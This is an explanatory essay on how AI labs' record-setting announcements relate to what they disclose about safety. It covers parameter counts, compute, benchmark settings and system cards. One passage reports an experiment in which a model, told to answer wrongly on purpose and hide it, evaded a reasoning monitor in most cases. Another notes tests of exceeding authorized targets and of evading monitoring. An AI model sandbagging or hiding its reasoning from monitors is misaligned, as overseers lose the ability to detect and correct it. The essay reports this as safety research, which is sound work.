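# Do record-setting AI announcements discourage labs from publishing safety details?

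## What is a record announcement, and which details bear on safety?

AI developers, and sometimes governments, often introduce a new model with a record announcement, a public claim that the model is the largest, the highest-scoring or the first of its kind, either in the world or in one country. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text and can then write, code and operate a computer. With the announcement, the developer may publish a much longer document about the model's risks and the tests it ran before release. Regulators, customers and researchers who cannot inspect the model themselves depend on what the developer chooses to put in these two documents.

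OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, begins with the claim that Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It then lists three scores: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games) and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also said that Astra came out of its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Whether a model ranks first depends on the test. A table in OpenAI's announcement shows Astra behind Claude Fable 5.1, from its rival Anthropic, on two broad measures: 61.2 against 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index,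 and 57.2% against 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam.

The second document, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), came out the same day. In it, OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, because with the right tools Astra can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also included that rating in the announcement and disclosed there that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The card shows how much harder. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to answer questions wrongly on purpose and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor reading the models' reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but under 11% of Astra's.

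One more comparison shows how a number changes between the two documents. In the announcement, Astra went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases on a new test, against 48% for Sol. In the card, Sol's figure is 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort, and OpenAI warns that a zero on this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. (The company expanded its caveats on the alignment tests on September 9, six days after launch.)

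OpenAI did not disclose a parameter count, total training compute or the name of any dataset in the announcement or in the card's section on data and training. In that section, OpenAI described the data as "diverse datasets" and mentioned a filter that reduces personal information.

### Sizes, scores and documents

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. In the simplest design, the model uses all of them to process every token, which is a word or part of a word. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is split into blocks called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. Such a model has both a total parameter count and a smaller active count, which is the number used for each token. A model with a trillion total parameters and 30 billion active ones needs roughly as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 30-billion-parameter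 model, but it needs enough memory for all trillion. A headline that gives only the total would therefore be accurate but a poor guide to what the model cost.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from about two operations per parameter per token to make a prediction and about four to adjust the parameters afterwards. For example, training a model with 30 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about $2.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. If a developer publishes any two of the three quantities, readers can estimate the third.

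A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing models. It is less useful if the questions, or near copies of them, were in the training data, a problem called train-test overlap. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download. Outsiders can count its parameters and rerun its benchmarks, but they cannot learn from the download what data the developer used or which safety tests it ran. They can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

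The documents have confusing names, but Samadi (2026) separates them by purpose in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*. A technical report mainly covers how a model was built and how well it performs. A system card is the developer's report, at release, on a model's abilities, risks, safety tests and safeguards; Google DeepMind calls its version a model card. A safety framework is a policy, published in advance, on which risks the developer tests for and what the developer will do when a model reaches a set level, such as OpenAI's "Critical".

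### The release checklist

Model and system cards are hard to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, gathered 22 of them, totaling about 476,000 words, and found that labs often run different tests, or the same test with different versions, tools and settings. Comparing cards requires a fixed list of questions, so the list below gives ten things a developer could disclose at release and what each would let an outsider check.

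1. Parameters, total and active. An outsider can tell whether a "largest model" was also an expensive one, and estimate what hardware it would take to run a leaked or downloaded copy.

2. Training compute. Some laws apply above a set amount. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above $10^{25}$ operations, and California's SB 53 draws its line for frontier models at $10^{26}$. OpenAI's 100,000 GPUs are not a compute total, because the length of the run and the useful speed of each chip are missing. If each chip managed $10^{15}$ useful operations a second (an assumption, but roughly right for recent chips), the cluster would pass $10^{26}$ in about twelve days and come near $10^{27}$ in a hundred. That is enough to guess which side of the line Astra is on, and not much more.

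3. Training data. An outsider could look for train-test overlap, and for hazardous material such as virology protocols. OpenAI worried about overlap itself: it built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws of the previous three months, and there Astra scored 39.0%. The drop from 100% need not all be overlap, since, as a footnote to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* explains, some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules. Access to the training data would help outsiders to separate the two explanations.

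4. The base model, if the developer started from an existing one. Known weaknesses may carry over, so an outsider knows where to look first. A named base also settles whether a country's "first" model began from scratch. Anthropic states in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its public model and its restricted one are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which tells a reader that only the safeguards stand between the public and the restricted abilities.

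5. Capability scores. These are the record itself, and an outsider can check it against rivals' scores. In some fields they are also a warning. A perfect score on ExploitBench is a benchmark record and evidence that the model can attack software.

6. Evaluation settings: the tools, time limits, number of attempts and surrounding software behind a score. Without them nobody can reproduce it. The foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3 reported in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup. It reached 99.9% with a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already described the effect of these two settings in July, in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and it footnoted them for Astra at launch. But its table set Astra's 99.9% beside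 7.8% for Sol, and Sol's figure came from the standard setup, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump.

7. Dangerous-capability results. These are tests of whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or could escape human control. An outsider needs the score and also the level that would have triggered action. For one virology test OpenAI gives both: Astra scored 55.78%, and the indicative threshold was 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves. On Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complained that he could not tell what higher number would have crossed the line.

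8. Outside testing. Who tested, with how much access and time, and what did they fail to finish? The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, examined how easily Astra could evade monitoring. It ran four tests in limited time, could not complete the ones in which the model acts as an agent, and made no claim about how monitorable the model is overall. A card with only the institute's name in it would have left a much rosier impression.

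9. Safeguards. An outsider can ask whether the protections match the abilities, and can try to break them. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company explains that its filters for the public model will go on blocking some harmless requests, because the model's cyber abilities have grown and it wants a wider margin.

10. Whether the safety results appeared by launch day. An outsider can check whether the first users had them. Dated corrections matter as well: on September 22 OpenAI revised Astra's health scores in the card because it had misconfigured the earlier tests.

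The last four items bear on safety most directly. Compute, data, base model and settings matter because outsiders need them to test the developer's claims. Total parameter count, the easiest figure to put in a headline, is probably the least informative of the ten about danger. Publishing more detail can also create risk, since a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen could help someone else do the same.

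### From model cards to public promises

The practice of publishing such documents is recent. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors proposed the model card, a short standard document to accompany a trained model. As Samadi describes it, the card would cover the model's intended use, how its makers evaluated it, ethical considerations, and how its performance varied across conditions and groups of people. Meta published a prototype "system card" in 2022, on the grounds that a product contains several models plus the rules and interfaces around them. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 shifted the focus towards severe risks. More than fifty experts took part in the testing, and OpenAI admitted in the card that its examples were selective and many of its evaluations incomplete.

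In July 2023 the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One commitment, quoted in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, was to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". The reports were to include safety evaluations, covering dangerous capabilities as far as a company could responsibly disclose them. The commitment set no deadline, and some people have argued that a company can keep it without releasing the report alongside the model.

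The Seoul commitments of May 2024 brought in companies from more countries. The first sixteen signatories included Zhipu AI of China, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, Mistral of France, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. They promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to provide "public transparency" on how they carried it out. They could withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. Companies had promised the White House a report on each significant model, whereas the Seoul signatories promised a policy. Under both agreements, companies could decide what was too sensitive to publish. Neither agreement carried a penalty, though laws have since made some of this compulsory.

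### Three kinds of omission

When a safety result is missing from a release document, the developer may never have run the test, in which case it is as ignorant of the result as the public. It may have run the test and kept the result to itself, perhaps for a good reason, so it knows something that its users don't. It may have published the result late, after people had used the model for days or weeks without being able to read about its risks. Or it may have shown the result only to a regulator, which leaves users dependent on the regulator to act.

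Outsiders can't tell these cases apart. In 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and Transformer noted that during those weeks it was unclear whether Google had done any safety testing. The later report settled that question. When a lab never publishes a report, outsiders have to rely on an outside tester, a regulator or an employee for the information. The unfinished British tests of Astra are public knowledge because the card mentions them. If OpenAI had left that passage out, readers could not have told whether the institute never began the tests, ran out of time, or finished them and found something alarming.

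This uncertainty applies to only part of the checklist. A developer knows how many parameters its model has and which base model it started from, and it can estimate the training compute closely enough. If those details appear nowhere, the developer chose to leave them out. A missing safety result is weaker evidence of a decision to conceal, because a team rushing to launch may have skipped the test or not finished writing it up.

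## How did model size become a mark of prestige, and why did some labs stop publishing it?

From 2020 to 2022, the best-known AI developers usually published their models' parameter counts, and several led their announcements with the number. The custom owes a lot to GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In its abstract, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported a record 175 billion parameters, ten times more than any earlier "non-sparse" (or dense) model, meaning one without a mixture-of-experts design. The paper also listed earlier increases in size, from 100 million parameters through 1.5 billion (OpenAI's GPT-2) to 17 billion, and noted that each had brought improvements.

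It was reasonable to care about model size. OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, the smallest with 125 million parameters, and average accuracy across 42 benchmarks rose with size. But OpenAI trained all eight on 300 billion tokens, so the larger versions also used far more compute, and the experiment could not separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more compute.

Outsiders ranked models by parameter count. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) introduced GPT-3 as "the largest known dense language model". *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a study of 26 Chinese models, treated parameter count as a rough proxy for performance.

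### Why a number brings prestige

A customer, an investor or a minister can't easily judge the quality of a research team, but anyone can see that 178 billion parameters is more than 175 billion. Economists call a visible stand-in for a hidden quality a signal. It is informative only if it is hard to produce without that quality. In 2020 the parameter count met that condition fairly well. In a dense model every extra parameter adds arithmetic for every token, so a very large model was evidence of money, chips and engineers who could keep the chips working together. The engineers mattered a great deal. In *GLM-130B*, the KEG research group at Tsinghua University in Beijing reports that it badly underestimated the difficulty of training a dense model with 130 billion parameters. Hardware failures, memory problems and unstable training delayed the project many times.

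AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, used its model's size to win customers. In August 2021 it launched Jurassic-1, with 178 billion parameters, and called it "the largest and most sophisticated language model ever released for general use by developers", Analytics India Magazine reported. The model was less than 2% larger than GPT-3. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* noted that three larger models already existed, so the record depended on the words "for general use by developers". Developers were also the customers AI21 wanted, since it hoped to challenge OpenAI's dominance in selling access to language models. AI21 wrote *Jurassic-1 Technical Details and Evaluation* to help developers decide whether the model suited them. In it, the company conceded that progress needs more than bigger networks, then added, "But size does matter." A record probably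 also helps attract investors and recruits, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the model itself.

States want prestige, which the political scientist Barry O'Neill, writing about nuclear weapons, defined as a belief about other people's beliefs. A country has it when members of a group generally think that the others credit the country with some desirable quality. A public ranking helps create this belief because everyone knows that everyone else has seen it. In *The Price of Prestige* (2018), Lilach Gilady argued that governments engage in conspicuous consumption, buying things like aircraft carriers and giant science projects partly because they are expensive and easy to see. A very large AI model fits this pattern. Officials who have to justify the spending can also point to the model as proof that an industrial policy is working.

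Ding and Xiao found this kind of national pride in Chinese press releases, media coverage and conference talks, which stressed that Chinese models were better than Western ones. Companies advertised that they had trained on Chinese chips and software. One expert at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a nonprofit with government sponsors, compared training large models to "an arms race in AI" and argued that BAAI had a duty to release its own.

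### A record that China gave up, then took back

Supercomputing shows how a government behaves when winning prestige conflicts with keeping a secret. Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's most powerful computers by how fast they solve a huge system of linear equations. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the list, recalled in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China has more supercomputer power than any other country* that Chinese institutions used to enter eagerly because a place in the top ten was "a trophy a country had to boast about". Chinese machines held first place from 2013 to 2017.

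Then China stopped submitting its best machines to the list. In 2022 a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of worsening relations with the United States (*China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). By then Washington had put at least twelve Chinese organizations linked to supercomputing on an export blacklist. Accounts of when the halt began vary from 2017 to 2023, perhaps because older Chinese machines stayed on the list for years.

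Chinese scientists published research done on the missing machines, and outsiders worked out roughly how powerful they were. But China avoided taking the official first place. In Ling's *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries*, Dongarra speculated that holding it might provoke the United States to restrict more technology. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* reports that Chinese researchers had also told Dongarra they were not permitted to submit results. Even China's domestic ranking left the machines out, as insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) noted. So for several years the Chinese authorities seem to have judged that official recognition would do them more harm than good.

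They changed course in June 2026, when LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, entered the list at number one. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reported its speed as 2.198 exaflops, or about 2.2 quintillion calculations a second, against 1.809 for the American machine El Capitan. In Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), Addison Snell, who runs a supercomputing research firm, said he was surprised that China had submitted the result and wanted recognition for it, but not by the speed. Tom's Hardware suggested that China was willing to submit it because LineShine runs on Chinese-designed processors, so Washington could not respond by cutting off Western parts.

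China still withheld the most sensitive facts. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, Dongarra (2026) gave the number of cores, the memory, the network layout and the power consumption, but noted that the exact processor model, the manufacturer and the fabrication process were not stated. Those missing details would be the most useful to an American official trying to tighten export controls.

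State media have promoted the win heavily. After LineShine kept its title in November, People's Daily's *LineShine's repeat TOP500 win highlights China's homegrown tech strength* (2026) recalled that in the 1980s China had to keep imported computers in glass rooms, and foreigners held the keys. But the November list had only 18 Chinese systems and 163 American ones, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). LineShine also came only fourth on a test closer to AI work, with 7.92 exaflops compared with El Capitan's 16.7. American cloud companies mostly don't enter the list, and an expert told Reuters that LineShine would not make the top five if they did.

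China first published scientific work from its fastest supercomputers without claiming the record. When it later claimed the record, it didn't name who made the chips. The case shows that a record and the details behind it can be published separately, but it isn't evidence about safety tests, because nobody publishes a system card for a supercomputer.

### The size race of 2021 and 2022

After GPT-3, Chinese developers quickly built larger models. In April 2021 Huawei and its partners presented PanGu-α, whose largest version had about 200 billion parameters. *PanGu-α* (2021) gives the hardware (2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors), the software (Huawei's MindSpore) and the amount of training text (1.1 terabytes, in Chinese). BAAI's Wu Dao 2.0 followed in June with 1.75 trillion parameters. Jurassic-1 came in August. In October the server maker Inspur released Yuan 1.0, with 245 billion.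 Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia built Megatron-Turing, with 530 billion, which *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) calls the "largest monolithic transformer based language model". "Monolithic" excluded mixture-of-experts models such as Wu Dao, which had more than three times as many parameters.

Almost every lab could hold some size record. GPT-3 was the largest dense model, Jurassic-1 was the largest that any developer could use, and Huawei called its model the world's largest for Chinese.

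The race for size also gave several of these companies a commercial reason to publish more technical detail, because a full account of a record training run advertises the tools they sell. Huawei makes Ascend chips and Nvidia makes GPUs. The Megatron-Turing paper names DeepSpeed and Megatron, Microsoft's and Nvidia's own training software, in its title, and it describes the computing infrastructure before the model's results.

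Safety was a smaller part of these documents, but some developers discussed it. Ding and Xiao found that 12 of the 26 Chinese projects they studied addressed ethics or governance, including bias, misuse and environmental harm. The Alibaba team behind M6-10T, a model with 10 trillion parameters, admitted that it could not remove all harmful material from its training data and recommended limiting access to some models. Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper included sections on misuse, fairness and energy use, but nothing like the later tests for dangerous capabilities.

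### Wu Dao 2.0 and the missing paper

BAAI unveiled Wu Dao 2.0 at its own conference in Beijing at the start of June 2021. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that the model had broken the record of 1.6 trillion parameters set by Google's Switch Transformer, and called it a signal of China's ambition to lead the world in AI (*Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model*, 2021). Tang Jie, the Tsinghua professor who led the project, described it as China's first trillion-scale model and the world's largest, according to AI Business' *Chinese AI academics claim to have created the world's largest language model* (2021). The launch also included a "virtual student", Hua Zhibing, who enrolled in Tang's department.

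News outlets abroad repeated the claim and sometimes went beyond it. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, called Wu Dao the world's most sophisticated language model and wrote that it surpassed Google's and OpenAI's models. Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI* stressed that Wu Dao had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3.

Ding and Xiao found no paper that clearly outlined the 1.75-trillion-parameter version of Wu Dao 2.0. They also found that Wu Dao 2.0 was a family of models, including separate ones for language and image generation, although news reports had implied a single system that could do everything. BAAI claimed the best results so far on nine international benchmarks. But when the podcast host in Eye on AI's *Wudao 2.0 (Jan/2022)* (2022) asked Tang how Wu Dao compared with GPT-3, Tang said his team had not tested this because it could not get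 access to GPT-3. Asked why the team had taken on the project, he said it wanted to build the largest model. He also said it had partly trained a model with 100 trillion parameters to prove that it could.

The GPT-3 paper is a useful contrast because OpenAI was chasing a size record too. Measured against the release checklist, Brown and colleagues covered a good deal:

- *Parameters.* They gave the total, and since the model is dense, that is also the active count. They added the number of layers (96) and other dimensions for the eight versions.
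- *Training compute.* They reported it in an appendix.
- *Training data.* A table lists five datasets with the size of each and its share of the training mix, such as 60% for filtered web pages and 3% for Wikipedia. Two of the five, Books1 and Books2, are little more than names.
- *Evaluation settings.* They explained how many worked examples the model saw before each question, and how they scored the answers.
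- *Train-test overlap.* They tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but a bug made them miss some. Retraining would have cost too much, so they measured the effect and marked or withheld the results that they trusted least.

OpenAI published that last admission even though it made the record look slightly worse. Wu Dao's developers were more open than OpenAI in some other ways. They released code and papers for several smaller models in the family, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights and offered access only through a paid service that was not available in China. The gap in Wu Dao's documentation concerned the record-setting model, and its developers had little incentive to fill it because the model's size had already been reported around the world without a paper.

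Some of the missing detail came out a year later in *GLM-130B*, where Tsinghua KEG explained that it had built the 1.75-trillion-parameter model by extending a dense model of 4.8 billion parameters with 480 experts. The group added that mixture-of-experts models do not perform as well as dense models of the same total size. Readers who knew this in June 2021 would have been less impressed by the "ten times GPT-3" claim.

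### What the big number costs

The rule of thumb for training compute, six times active parameters times training tokens, makes it possible to put a price on these records. For GPT-3 it gives

$$6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

operations. Nobody can do the same sum for Wu Dao, because the number of training tokens is missing. It is possible to turn the question around, though. Suppose that each token used about as many parameters as the original 4.8-billion model had, which is a guess. To match GPT-3's compute, Wu Dao would then have needed around 11 trillion training tokens. Tang put the cleaned text at 2.9 terabytes, which is roughly 2 trillion tokens at GPT-3's ratio of bytes to tokens. The team would have had to go through all of it more than five times. It probably used much less compute than OpenAI did, but only BAAI could settle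 the matter.

Two recent open-weight models make the point with better data. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in 2025 and reported 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active ones and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta reported 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculations are

$$\text{Kimi K2: } 6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.0 \times 10^{24}$$

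$$\text{Llama 3.1: } 6 \times (405 \times 10^{9}) \times (15.6 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

Meta's figure for Llama is also $3.8 \times 10^{25}$. Kimi K2 has about two and a half times as many total parameters as Llama, but its training took about 8% as much compute. By this estimate, Kimi K2 falls below the European Union's $10^{25}$ threshold, while Llama is well above it.

The table adds two models from the size race, with compute estimates from Ding and Xiao.

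| Model | Total parameters | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ | 1 |
| PanGu-α (2021) | 207 billion | $5.8 \times 10^{22}$ | 0.2 |
| M6-10T (2021) | 10 trillion | $5.5 \times 10^{21}$ | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 120 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ | 9 |

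M6-10T had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but used under 2% of the compute. Alibaba trained it on 512 GPUs in ten days. PanGu-α is dense, so its low compute figure has a different cause. Huawei's team stopped training after 40 billion tokens, and Ding and Xiao thought that a shortage of compute had hurt the model's performance.

By late 2021, a company could build a model with an enormous parameter count cheaply, so the count had lost much of its value as a signal. Compute is a better guide to cost, but it too is an imperfect guide to ability. Kimi K2 came out a year after Llama 3.1 and is much better at programming, because developers had learned to get more from the same amount of compute.

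### Why OpenAI stopped publishing the number

Researchers at Google's sister company DeepMind further weakened the case for size in 2022. They trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on far more text than was usual, and it beat their earlier model with 280 billion. This showed that more training data could matter as much as more parameters. Ding and Xiao report that the race for ever larger models eased after this. The Tsinghua group calculated from DeepMind's results that its own 130-billion-parameter model should have been trained on about 4 trillion tokens, ten times the number used.

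A year later OpenAI released GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, hardware, training compute, training method and how the dataset was built. OpenAI explained this in half a sentence, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". One chart in the report shows that training compute predicts performance across GPT-4 and smaller models, but OpenAI scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 equals 1, which hides how much compute it used.

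OpenAI's two reasons, competition and safety, both make some sense. A rival that knows a model's size, compute and data knows roughly what it would take to catch up. The safety argument is that the same knowledge would also help careless developers and push everyone to move faster. Both reasons justify leaving out the same details, so an outsider can't tell from the report alone which one counted for more. But Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist at the time, told The Verge that safety was not yet as salient a reason as competition.

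The safety argument also seems weaker for some of the omitted details than for others. A parameter count alone helps someone reproduce a model much less than a training method does, and GPT-3's count had been public for three years. Withholding both the count and the compute also prevents outsiders from estimating how large a step the new model is, which would help them judge its risks. OpenAI planned to share further technical details with more third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. OpenAI would choose who received those details.

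OpenAI still publicized records. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* announced in its abstract that GPT-4 had done better than about 90% of human candidates on a simulated bar exam. GPT-3.5, its predecessor, had scored in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, against 75.2% for the best previous system. Exam results make better headlines than parameter counts because most people know what a bar exam is, and competitors can learn much less from them about how to build the model.

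OpenAI still disclosed other details about GPT-4. It published the test settings for the main benchmarks, checked for overlap between the training and test data, and disclosed that parts of one benchmark had accidentally ended up in the training data. It also attached a long system card that covered risks such as disinformation and cyberattacks and described testing by outside experts. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) credits the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent for presenting benchmark comparisons, safety disclosures and limitations together.

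OpenAI's releases of GPT-3 and GPT-4 are hard to reconcile with a simple theory that pursuing records reduces disclosure. OpenAI claimed a record with both models. It was open about how it had built GPT-3 and had fairly little to report about severe risks. With GPT-4, it withheld technical details but had more to report about those risks. Competition is a good explanation for the missing details, and OpenAI cited it as a reason. But the safety section grew in the same release, perhaps because the model was more capable and many more people were going to use it.

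### Who still announces sizes

In 2025 and 2026, the developers who publish parameter counts are mostly those who release their models' weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, and users need the figure to work out what hardware to buy. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte of memory.

Prestige still plays a part. Governments that back national models still quote their sizes, and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, put "1 Trillion" in the title of its report on the Ling 2.0 family, *Every Activation Boosted* (2025). But some labs now give the active size along with the total. The largest Ling model has a trillion parameters, but each token activates only about 3.5% of the experts, and Ant Group claims the model needs roughly one-seventh of the active compute of a dense design. Moonshot likewise gave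 both the total and the active count for Kimi K2. Publishing both is an improvement on Wu Dao's launch, because a reader who also knows the number of tokens can work out the compute.

Companies that sell access to closed models have less reason to publish parameter counts, because customers never have to store the model and rivals would like to know its size. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI publicized the number of GPUs instead, which still conveys wealth and scale but reveals less about the design. Elon Musk, however, told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, would have 6 trillion parameters. He gave a figure of 3 trillion for its predecessor, so investors could compare the two models by size before they could test Grok 5.

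## How is a benchmark record made, and what does the announcement leave out?

Unlike a parameter count, a benchmark score depends on how the test was run as well as on the model. The developer chooses the benchmark and its version, the rivals in the table, the tools the model may use, the computing allowed for each question, the number of attempts and the variant of the model. The launches of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 give examples of all six choices.

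### The choices behind one percentage

Benchmarks change while keeping their names. FrontierCode tests whether a model's changes to a program are good enough for a real open-source project to accept. Astra scored 64.5% on it in OpenAI's September table but 42.8% in Anthropic's November one, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). The scores differ because OpenAI used the extended set of version 1.1 and Anthropic used version 2.0.

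The developer also decides how to sum up mixed results. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". In OpenAI's own coding table, Astra comes first in three of six rows, one of which is an internal OpenAI test. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, is slightly ahead on both FrontierCode rows (64.9% against 64.5%, and 53.5% against 53.3%). These are near-ties, so the table doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, but it supports the claim less than the wording suggests.

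Announcements also leave out some scores for rival models. The only Google model in OpenAI's table is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which has a score in 8 of 40 rows. Some gaps have good reasons. OpenAI left two Claude models out of three science tests because those models refuse most of the questions. Vonk (2026) points out in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* that seven rows of Anthropic's November table have a dash for either Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon was still in limited release, so Anthropic may have had no way to test it. Franzen counts Fable 5.2 or its restricted twin, Mythos 5.2, as leading on 13 of 15 score lines, but that count includes lines on which a main competitor has no score.

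Scores in the same comparison table may come from different procedures. For its June launch of Fable 5, Anthropic copied competitors' scores from those companies' own cards, according to Digital Applied (2026). OpenAI reran the Claude models itself on one health benchmark. Copying takes less work and lets each company show its model at its best, but it can put scores from different setups side by side.

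Tools and surrounding software can matter more than any of this. OpenAI's own settings raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%. At launch, OpenAI compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the standard setup. But in July it had reported that Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with those settings on. That is a fairer comparison, although the two scores come from different sets of games.

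Most current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels. On the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With reasoning switched off it scored 35.2%, higher than at low effort, so more reasoning didn't always raise the score. On its launch page, OpenAI reports "the maximum at any effort". The 99.9% was only about a point and a half above the 98.3% average of the six runs with OpenAI's settings, so reporting the maximum made little difference there.

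Scores on FrontierCode 2.0 are harder to compare because the models were run at different effort levels. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Carbon 41.1%, but Franzen notes that Anthropic's figure for Fable came from the "Xhigh" setting and the one for Carbon from "Medium". More effort costs more and doesn't always raise the score. At High, Fable scored 45.3% for an average of $6.72 a task. At Max, the average cost rose to $44.70 and the score fell below the Xhigh result. Developers sometimes report these settings incorrectly. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic corrected the model's system card, which had given the wrong effort level for its best result on the Vending-Bench test.

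The number of attempts is easier to work through. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. If Sol's failures had been independent bad luck, four attempts would have solved

$$1 - (1 - 0.559)^4 \approx 96\%$$

of the tasks. It fell far short of that, so it must have kept failing many of the same ones. OpenAI put the single-attempt figures in its table, which was the more modest choice. A lab that set its own best of four beside a rival's single attempt could make two equal models look 10 points apart.

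Finally, the model that set the record may not be the one on sale. OpenAI ran Astra on its exploit tests without the production safeguards, and the version it launched refuses to write working exploits. Vonk notes that the cybersecurity and biology numbers in the Fable column of Anthropic's table belong to Mythos 5.2, the restricted version. This practice is right for judging danger, since safeguards can fail, but the number is misleading for a customer choosing a product.

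How testers treat refusals also affects a model's ranking. Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and an older Claude model could answer in its place. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top of independent tests with these substitute answers, but significantly lower where testers counted refusals as failures, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

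Launch pages usually name the benchmark version and often disclose special tools or a substituted variant, mostly in footnotes. Google puts much of this on a separate methods page, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, directs readers there. The number of runs and the margin of error are harder to find. OpenAI's Astra tables have no error margins, though these would have helped readers compare close scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, Astra scored 96.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%. With so few questions, the standard error of a score near 96% is about 1.4 points, twice the difference between the two models.

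### The best of 27

A developer can also test many versions of a model and announce only the best. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Its operators, who founded the company LMArena, turn the votes into ratings. A model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of the contests between them.

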